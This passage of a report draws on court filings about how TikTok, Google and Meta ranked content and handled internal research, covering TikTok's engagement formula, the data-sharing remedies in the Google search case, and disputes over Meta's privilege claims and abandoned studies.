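TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, called it "highly irresponsible" of NPR to publish sealed information, and said that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. His second objection has some force because most of the recovered text is the state's summaries of studies and messages, which readers cannot compare with the originals. But Haurek did not dispute any particular number in his published statement.

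### The 260-video habit figure

TikTok defined the "habit moment" as the point at which a new user had watched 260 videos within a week of opening an account. According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, the figure appeared in internal presentations on how to raise retention, or how many users keep coming back. This suggests that employees saw the habit as something to encourage, at least when they gave those presentations.

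Companies often find such thresholds by comparing the early activity of users who stayed with that of users who left. If TikTok did the same, the figure is only a correlation. People who enjoy the app will watch a lot in their first week and tend to return, whether or not reaching about 260 videos has any effect on them.

Kentucky drew a much stronger conclusion, that "in under 35 minutes, an average user is likely to become addicted". The state calculated the time itself, multiplying TikTok's figure of 260 videos by eight seconds to get 2,080 seconds, or 34 minutes and 40 seconds. The word "addicted" is also Kentucky's. TikTok videos can be as short as eight seconds, but that isn't how long people usually watch one. At an average of 30 seconds, a number made up for illustration, the same 260 videos would take 130 minutes, possibly spread over several days.

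### A time limit judged by press coverage

TikTok also built a tool that, by default, prompts teenagers after 60 minutes of use in a day. In the company's tests, their average use fell 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day to roughly 107, which is still about 47 minutes past the prompt. Kentucky alleged that TikTok did not revisit the issue.

Allyn and colleagues report from the complaint that the company measured the tool's success by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." Another employee said the goal was to contribute to retention and the number of daily active users. An executive said that a separate feature, videos urging people to take a break, made a good talking point with policymakers but was "not altogether effective".

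A success measure is good evidence of what a project was for, since teams use it to decide whether the work was worth doing. TikTok may have had more than one here, because it also counted the minutes, which is how we have the figure of 107. The small effect is also weaker evidence against the company than it seems. A 1.4% loss of time is nearly five times the 0.29% that Meta measured for hidden like counts, and TikTok released its feature while Meta decided against hiding like counts by default. The comparison is rough, because TikTok's figure covers only teenagers.

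A TikTok strategy paper on "digital wellbeing" from September 2021, disclosed later, suggests why public trust might have been the measure. The Tech Oversight Project lists it among exhibits from the federal docket in January 2026. According to the paper, internal research had found that users' "biggest usage deterrent is that they think the platform is addictive". If so, a tool that made the app look less addictive could increase overall use, even if it cut average daily use by a minute. The paper also called compulsive use "rampant" and argued that users needed better tools to manage it, so some employees apparently did want such features to work.

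### The leaked formula

The earlier disclosure, about the ranking system, came in December 2021, when Ben Smith, then a *New York Times* columnist, reported on an internal document headed "TikTok Algo 101". TikTok's engineers in Beijing had written it for nontechnical employees, and the company confirmed that it was genuine. The employee who gave it to the newspaper was worried about videos that could encourage self-harm. The document may not have been very secret, since Pixel Envy's *That Secret TikTok Document Obtained by the New York Times* links to a report that it had circulated publicly for a year under another name.

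The document lists four goals for the algorithm, which Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, gives as "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value". It also names an "ultimate goal", adding daily active users. To serve that goal, according to Gizmodo, the company optimised the feed to keep people coming back and to keep them watching for longer. The system gives every candidate video a score and shows the user those with the highest:

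score = P_like × V_like + P_comment × V_comment + E_playtime × V_playtime + P_play × V_play

The newspaper did not define the symbols. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, plausibly interprets each P as the predicted chance that this user will like, comment on or play the video, E_playtime as the estimated time the user will spend watching it, and each V as the value TikTok places on the action. If that interpretation is right, the formula has the same structure as Meta's "value model". Julian McAuley, a computer scientist who reviewed the document for the newspaper, found the design "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff". FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021) also quotes McAuley's view that the company's advantage came from its huge volume of data and highly engaged users.

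The engineers called the equation "highly simplified" and said the real one was much more complicated but followed the same logic. They wrote that the system might, for example, rank a video higher if the user had watched its creator before, and lower if the user had already seen a video in the same category that day. It also penalised videos that openly asked for likes.

### How one weight changes the order

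Suppose the system has to choose between showing a user a 20-second joke and a three-minute story. All the numbers in this example, including the weights, are invented.

| Action | Weight (V) | Joke: prediction | Joke: points | Story: prediction | Story: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 10 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Comment | 20 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Seconds watched | 0.02 | 15 | 0.3 | 60 | 1.2 |
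| Play at all | 1 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| **Total** | | | **5.2** | | **3.4** |

The joke comes first because the user is three times as likely to like it. If someone raises the weight on each second watched from 0.02 to 0.1, the joke's playtime points rise from 0.3 to 1.5 and the story's from 1.2 to 6.0. The story then comes first, with a total of 8.2 to the joke's 6.4. The two videos tie at 5.8 when the weight is 0.06, and the story leads at any higher weight.

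The predictions are the same in both cases because neither the user nor the models that forecast the user's behavior have changed. An expert who examined only those models would therefore miss the reason for the new order. Knowing the weight on playtime would not be enough either. Doubling all four weights leaves the order unchanged, so a weight of 0.06 can be interpreted only relative to the other three.

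The published account of "Algo 101" gives no values for the weights. In July 2021, *Wall Street Journal* reporters had tried to infer them using more than 100 automated accounts posing as users with different interests. They concluded that the system relied most on how long an account watched a video, whether it watched again and whether it paused. The test showed that lingering on a video affects which videos TikTok shows next. It could not cleanly separate the weight on playtime from the predicted playtime, because an increase in either raises a video's ranking.

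### Reasons without weights

The leaked formula therefore shows which predicted actions TikTok rewarded, but not why it gave a second of viewing the value it did. The Kentucky papers give reasons for decisions but no weights.

An internal TikTok report found "a high volume of … not attractive subjects" in the app's main feed. Kentucky's investigators wrote that TikTok then changed its algorithm to show fewer of them. If the state is right that the report led to the change, the motive is unusually clear. Their account does not include the size of the change or the name of whoever approved it.

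This account seems to conflict with how TikTok's staff described the system. In an August complaint, the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General (2026) quotes one internal document on an algorithm that "doesn't care about the content" and another that calls the recommendations "content-neutral". The account and the staff's descriptions could both be accurate if the predictions rely only on user behaviour and engineers add boosts and penalties afterwards, much as "Algo 101" describes.

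Employees did not always think that a high score meant a good video. After press reports in 2022 about children stripping on TikTok's live-streaming service, the company investigated, and one official concluded that the most engaging content might not be what the company wanted on the platform. The four-term formula would not distinguish wanted from unwanted content, so TikTok would have to remove such material separately or subtract points for it.

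### What later filings confirmed

Pennsylvania's complaint, which is still partly redacted, has the most direct statement linking revenue to ranking. Someone at TikTok wrote in an internal document that its advertising business "encourages optimization for time spent in the app, through our recommender algorithm" and through the design of new features. Another document sets out a plan to find the best time and number of notifications for each user "to maximize [daily active users] and retention". That plan specifies the quantity to increase and the settings to adjust, so it is closer to a training objective than anything in the published Kentucky material, although it concerns notifications rather than the feed.

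Pennsylvania contrasts these records with an April 2023 talk in which TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, said that the company's "goal is not to optimize and maximize time spent". The advertising document does not disprove this, because it shows an incentive to optimise for time rather than an instruction to do so. The complaint also gives no date for the document, and TikTok could have changed its approach before the talk. But together with a formula that rewards playtime, the document makes Chew's denial difficult to accept without records of what TikTok optimised for instead.

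Several state complaints repeat the same claims, so the repetition adds less support than it seems to. Massachusetts released a less redacted version of its complaint on 3 February 2025. Hunton's *Massachusetts AG Unveils Internal TikTok Documents in Lawsuit Alleging Child Addiction Strategies*, a law firm's summary, mentions a finding that teenagers had the highest "Life Time Value" to the company, and that TikTok had reached 95% of a market by 2020. Kentucky had also cited 95%, as the estimated share of smartphone users under 17 who opened TikTok at least monthly. Both states were in the group that sued in October 2024, so they were probably quoting the same files.

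A phrase quoted in a complaint is better confirmed when lawyers produce the document itself. KSL's *'Slot machine effect'* reported that phrase from Utah's unredacted complaint. At the October 2025 hearing in Los Angeles, the plaintiffs' lawyers displayed TikTok records that used the same phrase, according to Bloomberg Government.

In allegations that a judge unsealed on 7 October 2026, New York also described how TikTok tested "Algo Refresh", a tool for resetting a user's recommendations. In 2023 TikTok allegedly gave thousands of people who switched it on, including children, a version that did nothing, then compared them with users of the working version to see how long each group stayed and how advertising revenue changed. The Reuters report *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Jones, 2026) quotes a product manager's objection that a placebo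 group "completely conflicts" with a feature meant to give users control.

In 2021, TikTok began a separate test in which it withheld a new safety feature from 10% of its American users to learn whether the feature reduced time on the app, according to Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026). One of the users without the feature was a teenager who died by suicide. TikTok acknowledged in a court filing that some users may keep "the original experience" during tests, but denied that this made the app less safe for them. It also said that it regularly tests new features, as most companies do.

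Comparison groups are a normal part of testing, and TikTok needed one to know whether the feature worked. The outcomes it chose to measure are more revealing. If New York is right, TikTok, like Meta, checked how much safety features reduced the time users spent on the app and, for Algo Refresh, how much they reduced revenue. The published allegations do not show how large a loss would have led TikTok to drop a feature.

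Judges have confirmed little of this so far. The Scott Circuit Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2026) let Kentucky's case continue in February, but at that stage the judge had to assume the state's factual allegations were true. Alabama's case was the first state suit set for trial, and TikTok settled it in September for up to $300 million.

The states are still asking for basic records. New Jersey has accused TikTok of giving evasive answers for months about whether detailed data on user engagement exists, according to Law360's *NJ Says TikTok Is Withholding Key Child Usage Data*. In New York's case, *People v TikTok Inc* (Supreme Court, New York County, 2026), the company's lawyers did not dispute that they had neither sought nor produced any documents from ByteDance Ltd., the parent company that, according to the state, created and owns the algorithm. They argued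 that searching ByteDance's board papers would be futile. The judge called that position "entirely confounding", since New York had already obtained two relevant board presentations by subpoenaing a ByteDance director, and gave TikTok and ByteDance 30 days to produce financial records and board materials. The state's motion had not asked for the ranking code or its weights.

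## Human ratings and clicks in Google Search ranking

The social media cases have so far produced few details about the data that ranking models learned from, but the US government's search monopoly case against Google produced many more. Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington had to decide how much Google's search engine learned from records of its users' behavior, and then whether rivals should get some of those records. The case is the closest precedent for a court ordering a company to hand over preference data. Clicks are preference data because a person who clicks the third search result instead of the first has recorded which result they preferred.

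The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020, and a larger group of states followed in December. In August 2024, after a trial, Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that go with it. He ruled on remedies on 2 September 2025, after a second trial. That ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), describes Google's ranking data in unusual detail.

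### A dispute about the value of clicks

Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers billions of dollars to make its search engine the default. The plaintiffs argued that these deals reinforced themselves because default placement brought Google more queries, the clicks that followed improved its results, and better results made it harder for a rival to win the next default. This argument depended on how much the ranking systems learned from clicks, so engineers had to explain that in court.

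The plaintiffs wanted to show that clicks were essential. Their summary of the first trial's evidence, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024), is 509 pages long. *Here's Why Scale Is Vital for Search Engines*, an extract from one of their filings reposted online, quotes a Google document that mentions the company's "inability to understand documents" and names clicks as the reaction Google relies on "most heavily in web ranking". The plaintiffs chose that quotation, and its missing date matters because newer language models understand pages much better than Google's older systems did. Mehta accepted that such models had reduced the need for user data, but found no evidence that they had replaced it.

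### How ratings and clicks reach the ranking

Google crawls trillions of web pages, tries to leave out spam and duplicates, and stores the rest in an index. It then scores pages using what it calls signals. A simple signal might be the number of times people clicked a page after typing a certain query, while a complex one might be the output of a deep-learning model. Google combines these signals into others until it has a set of "top-level" signals, such as quality and popularity, which contribute to the final score.

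Some of the human judgment in this system comes from paid raters, who score search results against written guidelines. Google uses the scores to measure the quality of its results and to judge proposed changes. When used this way, the scores are a proxy metric rather than part of a training objective.

The rest of the data comes from users. Google logs which link a person clicks, how long they hover over it, and whether they return from the page and how quickly. A system called Glue stores these records along with the query, the user's location and device type, and what appeared on the results page. Navboost is the part of Glue that covers ordinary web links. It adds up the clicks for each query, and Lehman, a Google engineer, described it in court as "just a giant table".

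Someone still has to decide which clicks such a table counts. Suppose 300 people click page A after a certain query and 200 of them return to the results within seconds, while 200 people click page B and only 20 return. Page A has more total clicks, but B would lead 180 to 100 if Google ignored clicks followed by a quick return. A rival or an expert who had the raw records would therefore still need Google's counting rule to know which page Google treats as the users' choice.

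Google builds Navboost from 13 months of queries and clicks by users worldwide. Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much, so Google receives roughly 16 times as much data.

RankEmbed, a deep-learning model, learns from raters as well as users. It compares the meaning of a query with the meaning of a page, so it can find a useful page that lacks some of the words the user typed. Google trains it and a later version, RankEmbedBERT, on a portion of 70 days of search logs plus the raters' scores. The models use a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models were trained on, yet produce better results. Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search, testified that RankEmbedBERT particularly helped with "long-tail" queries, which are rare or unique but together make up a large share of searches.

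Google therefore uses the raters' scores both to train the model and to measure the quality of its results. If the guidelines lead raters to score some kind of page too highly, the model can learn to favour such pages, and the quality measure will then show an improvement. Google would need separate evidence, such as user behaviour in live tests, to notice the mistake.

The published opinion blacks out the portion of the 70 days that Google uses. Nayak called it a "small fraction" of the company's traffic. If the earlier models used 13 months of logs, as Navboost does, a hundredth of that would be about four days' worth, or some 6% of the 70 days. This is a guess, because Mehta did not identify those models. Mehta also does not say how Google weighs ratings against clicks in RankEmbed when they conflict. Raters might prefer a hospital's page about a disease, for example, while users click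 on a forum thread. That balance would matter more than the missing percentage to anyone studying how Google chose what to optimise.

### Why both sides explained the training

Training details are background in the injury cases. The Los Angeles jury could find Meta and YouTube negligent without learning any ranking weights. Mehta, by contrast, examined Google's datasets one at a time and asked how much of each came from the extra users the illegal deals had brought in.

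The plaintiffs lost where they could not show how Google used particular data. Two exhibits suggested that Google's popularity signal used records of visits in its Chrome browser and counts of links between pages. No witness explained how, and Judge Mehta declined to order disclosure on "an uncertain record". The plaintiffs also showed that Google used "Search data" to train MAGIT, a model that helps write the AI summaries above search results, but they did not establish what kind of data it was, how much Google used or how much it mattered.

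Google had its own reason to be forthcoming, because it could protect a signal by showing that engineering, rather than user data, had produced most of its value. Its computer science expert, James Allan, explained that the quality signal depends heavily on PageRank, which rates a page by the links that lead to it. Mehta let Google keep that signal. Because of this incentive, the testimony and design documents covered the main ranking systems well, even though Google had let internal chats be deleted automatically. A company that faces an injury claim usually has less to gain from explaining its systems in this way.

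At the remedies trial, a Google witness, Collins, testified that the company had considered using click and query data to pre-train its base Gemini models, but had decided that the benefits were not worth the cost. Witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI said that their companies did not use such data for base models either. The subject came up because the plaintiffs wanted Gemini's training data. Similar testimony would help explain the choice of a reward signal, because it would show an option the company considered and why the company rejected it.

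Most of the record is less helpful for understanding Google's choices. It shows which data Google used and how valuable that data would be to a competitor. Nobody in the case had much reason to ask why the guidelines define a good result as they do, or whether Google had considered a definition that would serve users better.

### The data Google must share

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), the order Mehta entered on 5 December 2025, treats Google's records as follows.

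| Data | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Click and query records behind Glue, including Navboost | Google must share them at least twice |
| Click and query records used to train RankEmbed | Google must share them at least twice |
| Raters' scores | The plaintiffs agreed that Google could keep them |
| Page addresses, crawl times, spam scores and similar index data | Google must share one snapshot |
| Quality and popularity signals | Mehta refused |
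| Data used to train Gemini models | Mehta refused |
| Algorithms, ranking signals and trained language models | The judgment exempts them as intellectual property or trade secrets |

Mehta considered the click records a fruit of the illegal deals. Google had paid for the raters' scores, and the September opinion lists them among "modest proprietary data" that the plaintiffs were not seeking. A court that applied the same reasoning to an AI company might order it to share its users' thumbs-up clicks but let it withhold the comparisons it had bought from raters. Those comparisons, and the instructions given to the raters, would be better evidence than the clicks of what the company wanted.

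The order also limits rivals to data from users in the United States, whereas Navboost learns from users worldwide. Rivals will pay Google's marginal cost of supplying the data and may not sell it or pass it on without permission.

Only a "Qualified Competitor" can receive anything. Such a company must meet security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to invest and compete in search or search advertising. AI companies can qualify, and the licence will let them use the data in question-answering chatbots, so a chatbot developer could train on Google's click data. Google wanted recipients to prove their eligibility every year, warning that "the incentives for mischief" would be enormous. The plaintiffs called the yearly requirement red tape. Mehta sided with Google in a second ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's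 *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 5 December, but expected that established competitors such as Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI would have no trouble meeting the requirement.

### Copying, incentives and privacy

Google argued that a rival could use the click records to copy its ranking. Allan testified that a company could fine-tune a language model on the data until it mimicked Google's order of results. But Allan said that the question had been whether rivals could improve their systems, "not whether they could be as good as Google". Mehta replied that improving rivals was the purpose of the remedy. Rivals would still have to build their own models and infrastructure, and the copying Allan described would be harder without the quality and popularity signals.

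Kevin Murphy, an economist who testified for Google, objected that the company would invest less in search if it had to share the returns, and that rivals would invest less if they could rely on Google's work. Mehta capped the number of disclosures because of this concern. The plaintiffs' economist, Chipty, expected stronger rivals to push Google to keep innovating. Mehta added that Google could not cut back on search because of competition from AI products.

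The privacy objection is harder to answer. Mehta gave the example of someone in a small town who searches for a rare health condition. The query and location could identify that person even with the name removed. Experts for both sides agreed that Google could share some data safely if it first applied techniques such as adding random noise or enforcing k-anonymity, which requires each record to be indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. If k were 50, Google might have to drop or blur any query that fewer than 50 people had made.

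Rivals most need data on rare queries. One witness, Smutny, testified that the data would not be very useful to a search engine without them. When Google shared search data under European law, its privacy filters removed 99% of queries. Mehta cited that loss as a reason not to fear copying, but it is equally a reason to doubt that the remedy will help competitors. If the American filters are similarly strict, rivals will mostly receive common queries, which they already see often.

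Even complete data might not change the market much. Mehta cited an economic study in which Allcott and co-authors estimated that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing users who click on a result from 23.5% to 24.8%. In a more speculative calculation, they put the resulting shift in market share at about one percent. They studied only desktop computers, where Bing is already comparable to Google. The gain could be larger on phones, where Bing handles 1.3% of queries and Google 94.9%. After the September ruling, the Knight-Georgetown Institute warned that Mehta had cut back the plaintiffs' proposals so much that the sharing of both index and user data might be ineffective.

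The filters were still undecided when Mehta entered the judgment. The plaintiffs must set the privacy safeguards in consultation with a five-person Technical Committee of outside experts, and Google then has up to six months to implement them.

### Confidential access to the code

The Technical Committee, whose work Google pays for, can see much more than Google's rivals can. Under the Final Judgment, it may interview Google's employees, copy their documents, and study the company's source code and algorithms. Its members could therefore learn the counting rule behind Navboost, or how RankEmbed balances clicks against ratings, if they needed to know it to enforce the judgment.

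The public would not find out, because members must sign confidentiality agreements and may not make public statements about the committee's work. They report to the plaintiffs every three months for the first three years and every six months after that. Mehta can receive their reports as evidence in a dispute over enforcement, but nobody may use them in another case. A parent suing Google over YouTube, for example, could not use the committee's findings about how the company trains a ranking model.

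### The appeal

Both sides have appealed. Google told the appeals court in Washington in October 2026 that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" and that this principle settles the case, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). If the court overturns the finding of liability, the order to share data will be overturned too.

MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported in July that enforcers had asked the court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. According to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, the states want a ban on payments for default placement and argue that Google could otherwise use the proceeds of its illegal conduct to buy future defaults.

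The parties are also still fighting in the trial court over how to carry out the remedies. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* describes Google's complaint that the enforcers are demanding more than Mehta intended. The two sides did jointly ask the appeals court to prioritize the case and hear arguments as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

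## Research and messages that companies withheld, stopped or deleted

Meta had less reason than Google to explain its systems in court, and its lawyers fought to withhold some records. On 25 August 2026, a week into the states' trial against Meta, Judge Gonzalez Rogers let the states see the full text of an internal chat that Meta had partly blacked out as legally privileged. The states questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about the chat the same day.

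### A slide deck for Instagram's managers

The chat took place on 7 July 2023, while Instagram employees who worked on teenagers' well-being were preparing slides for Mosseri and the head of product, Max Eulenstein. At least six company lawyers were editing the slides. According to MLex (2026), the lawyers removed figures showing that teenagers saw harmful posts about bullying, suicide, hate and nudity 1.5 times as often as adults, and posts about eating disorders 2.5 times as often. They also changed a line saying that teenagers and parents were "worried" about social media to say that they "care deeply" about it. The figures described what Instagram's systems were showing people, and the slides were for the managers who could change those systems.

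One employee, Meagan Palatino, guessed that the lawyers did not want "a paper trail". Palatino also copied in an in-house lawyer's instruction that the slides should leave "no litigation exposure risk for Max or Adam". The instruction is second-hand, but it is better evidence of the lawyers' purpose than Palatino's guess.

Mosseri told the court "This is all news to me", and said that legal review was meant to give executives the best possible information. Francesco Fogu, a design director who took part in the chat, testified that when the lawyers cut material from the beginning of the deck, the team moved it to a later part. He also said the meeting led to Teen Accounts, a set of default protections that Instagram launched in 2024. If he is right about the deck, Mosseri saw the numbers anyway. Comparing the original slides with the final ones would settle the point. Magistrate Judge Peter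 Kang had ordered Meta in May to produce the original of what appears to be the same deck, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

### Legal advice and business advice

Kang, who decides discovery disputes in the federal cases, had accepted that parts of the chat were privileged. Gonzalez Rogers overruled that decision because she thought the lawyers had been giving business advice.

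The judge had explained the distinction between legal and business advice four days earlier, when Meta tried to limit the testimony of Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher who was expected to say that in-house lawyers had pressed for changes to research findings. Federal courts in California look at a communication's primary purpose to decide whether it is privileged. The Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) quotes her view that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are "business advice" and "not protected". She still planned to rule on each communication separately, and she found one exhibit fully protected because it contained only a lawyer's legal opinion. She also doubted that Sattizahn's work on virtual reality was relevant.

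Gonzalez Rogers added that privilege for the advice does not cover the underlying facts. If a lawyer privately tells a researcher to revise report "A" and the company publishes it as "A1", the researcher can generally testify about what was in "A". The same reasoning should apply to a ranking system. If a lawyer advised engineers to cut a weight from 0.3 to 0.1, the advice might stay secret, but an engineer could still have to testify that the weight used to be 0.3.

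### The crime-fraud exception

Even real legal advice loses attorney-client privilege if the client uses it to further a crime or fraud. A company can ask its lawyer in confidence whether it must keep a report, but if it asks for help destroying the report during a lawsuit, the crime-fraud exception applies and the other side can read the exchange.

The District of Columbia, which sued Meta separately in October 2023, relied on this exception to get four documents. Meta had produced them but took them back in 2025 after the District's lawyers pointed out that they seemed to contain legal communications. Under the District's law, the side challenging privilege must show probable cause that the client sought a lawyer's help with a crime or fraud and that someone misused the advice. Courts there extend the exception to other serious misconduct that undermines the legal process. The judge reads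 the documents privately before deciding, since arguing about them openly would reveal their contents.

In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia ruled for the District. Her *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes four documents. In two of them, researchers passed on advice to remove passages about teenagers' developmental vulnerability because government investigators could use them. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth was about a presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content, and is almost certainly the chat of 7 July 2023, since the subject matches and the latest of the four documents has that date.

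Williams rejected the argument that Meta had given up its privilege by publicly denying that it buried research. But she found probable cause to believe that Meta had followed its lawyers' advice in order to obscure its liability while related lawsuits were pending. She did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

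Curley's *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (2026) reports that Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026 and accused Meta of "sleight of hand" in how it now described the communications. The District's appeals court left her orders in place in July without quite endorsing them. It explained that it could step in only if the record "clearly and indisputably" ruled out her conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026).

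Two California judges considered the same four documents and reached the opposite result. Kang held that no evidence had been destroyed, because versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, sets out Kang's reasoning on each document. In the first two, employees discussed rewording a proposal for a study called MYST but did not change it. The slides did change, but Meta had kept the earlier versions. It had not produced these or the earlier versions of some study documents, and Kang ordered it to hand them over. Kang warned that the ruling would lose its basis if those versions turned out not to exist.

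Three days after Kang, Judge Kuhl in Los Angeles decided that lawyers may advise a company on the direction of its research and on whether to publish it, provided nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. In their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice rely on both California rulings and object that almost any advice on reducing legal risk could count as "obfuscating" liability under Williams's test. They have a point, because good advice often makes a claim harder to prove.

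Kang's approach works well for edited documents because the plaintiffs can compare the drafts. It works less well for the third document, because when a lawyer persuades researchers to drop a question from a study, plaintiffs can find the question in the old draft, but nobody collected the answers.

The exception can also fail because of timing. In a copyright suit over Meta's AI training, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) refused to apply it to a document because the plaintiffs had not argued that the alleged crime was still under way when Meta created the document.

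### Records that arrived late

Plaintiffs can win a privilege dispute and still get the records too late to use them fully. Meta removed 73,841 documents from its privilege logs, the lists of what it was withholding, and produced them months after fact discovery had closed. A lawyer who found an important email among them might already have used up the time allowed for questioning its author. Atkins (2026), in *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log*, reports that the plaintiffs planned to ask for sanctions.

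Shortly before the states' trial, a magistrate judge also ordered Meta to produce data on who had viewed and worked on dozens of the exhibits, according to Law360's *Meta Must Produce Collaborator Metadata In Addiction Suits*. This data can help show whether an executive who doesn't remember a document ever opened it.

During the trial, Gonzalez Rogers called one of Meta's in-house lawyers "absolutely wrong" about the standard for privilege. She raised the subject again on 26 August while approving Meta's settlement with the states. A week later, lawyers for the injury plaintiffs asked her to appoint a special master, an outsider who would check Meta's privilege claims. They argued that Meta could not be trusted to check its own claims, according to Law360's *In re*, a running digest of the litigation.

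On 22 September a federal judge in the case ordered Meta to review its privilege claims on 300 documents again, so Meta was still the first to check those claims. Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that the plaintiffs had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the abbreviation used in the logs. The hats suggest that employees joked about privilege, but not that any particular claim was false.

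### Project Mercury

Meta stopped research that would have produced some of the most useful evidence about its products. In 2019 and 2020, it worked with the survey firm Nielsen on an experiment called Project Mercury. They planned to have people deactivate their Facebook and Instagram accounts for a month, according to After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence*, a post by researchers who want to keep children off social media. Meta described the design as "of much higher quality" than existing studies.

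Meta ran a one-week pilot in which people who stopped using Facebook reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less. Meta then ended the project without publishing the result. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes the school districts' allegation that Meta dismissed the findings internally as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. One employee disagreed, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". The plaintiffs also allege that Meta lied to Congress about what it knew.

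When the filing became public in November 2025, Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the problem was "expectation effects", in which people's beliefs about a change affect how they say they feel. The pilot was meant to test whether the design could overcome these effects. "Unfortunately, they did not," Stone wrote of the attempts, according to Legal Reader. Fast Company South Africa also quotes him as saying that the result "doesn't show anything about the actual effect of using the platform".

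Expectation effects are a real problem in studies that ask people to quit Facebook. Participants know they have quit, and those who have read that Facebook causes depression may expect to feel better. If the filing quotes the internal comment about the media narrative fairly, Meta gave much the same reason at the time, rather than inventing it for the lawsuit.

According to Firstpost's *What was Project Mercury that Meta quietly shut down* (2025), Stone said that people who thought Facebook was bad for them felt better without it. Expectations can exaggerate an effect that is also real, so his claim that the result shows nothing is too strong. Meta could have asked people beforehand whether they thought Facebook was bad for them, then compared those who did with those who didn't. If the others felt no better without it, Meta's explanation would be much stronger. The published extracts do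 not include that comparison.

Testing different ranking weights instead would largely remove the expectation problem, because users would not need to know which version of the feed they had. Participants would need to give general consent, since the experiment might affect their mental health. Stone's reason is a good argument for redesigning the study, but it only weakly supports ending it.

Outside studies do not settle whether cutting social media use improves well-being. After Babel cites a review by Burnell and co-authors, which found that sustained cuts improved well-being by an average of about 0.22 standard deviations. If well-being followed a bell curve, that would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. But participants in these studies usually know they have cut back, so their expectations could account for some of the gain. Reason (2025) describes a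 different problem with a study from the six weeks before the 2020 US election, in which less than one percent of the people invited completed the experiment.

### The audit of addictive features

In autumn 2018, before Mercury, Facebook employees proposed a public audit of features that might encourage compulsive use, including autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications about likes. Duffy reports in *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were ‘addictive,’ documents show* that the researchers suspected some features could "promote frequent, automatic, undesired behaviors". They wanted outside experts to make the audit credible and suggested Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist. But employees worried that Harris might recommend changes that Facebook's product teams would not make.

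A separate planning document listed benefits for the company, such as a chance to answer "extreme" claims in the press and to "preempt any regulations". It also listed a loss of engagement as a possible drawback. Meta never carried out the audit. Its spokesperson, Liza Crenshaw, told Duffy that other research had informed design changes such as parental controls and default settings for teenagers.

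Meta did publish its 2018 survey of problematic use in May 2019. Such a survey can estimate how many people struggle to control their use. The proposed audit might have linked that struggle to a particular feature, which would have been more useful to a designer and more damaging in court. The released documents show what worried employees, but not who dropped the proposal or why.

### Google's deleted chats

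Google permanently lost many of its employees' chats, whereas Meta had kept its old drafts. In 2008, Google made "off the record" the default setting for internal messages, and a memo to staff that year mentioned the legal and regulatory matters the company faced. One-to-one chats then disappeared after 24 hours unless an employee turned the history on. When Google had a duty to preserve evidence, it left employees to decide which chats were relevant. It did not stop the automatic deletion for employees covered by that duty until February 2023, more than two years after the Justice Department sued it over search.

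Judge James Donato, who heard Epic Games' suit over Google's Android app store, found in March 2023 that Google had meant to keep the chats from being used in litigation. That finding allowed him to impose the harsher measures under Rule 37(e). He ordered Google to pay some of the other side's legal costs and later told the jury that it could infer the missing chats would have hurt Google's case. The jury found for Epic that December, though nobody can say how much the instruction influenced the verdict.

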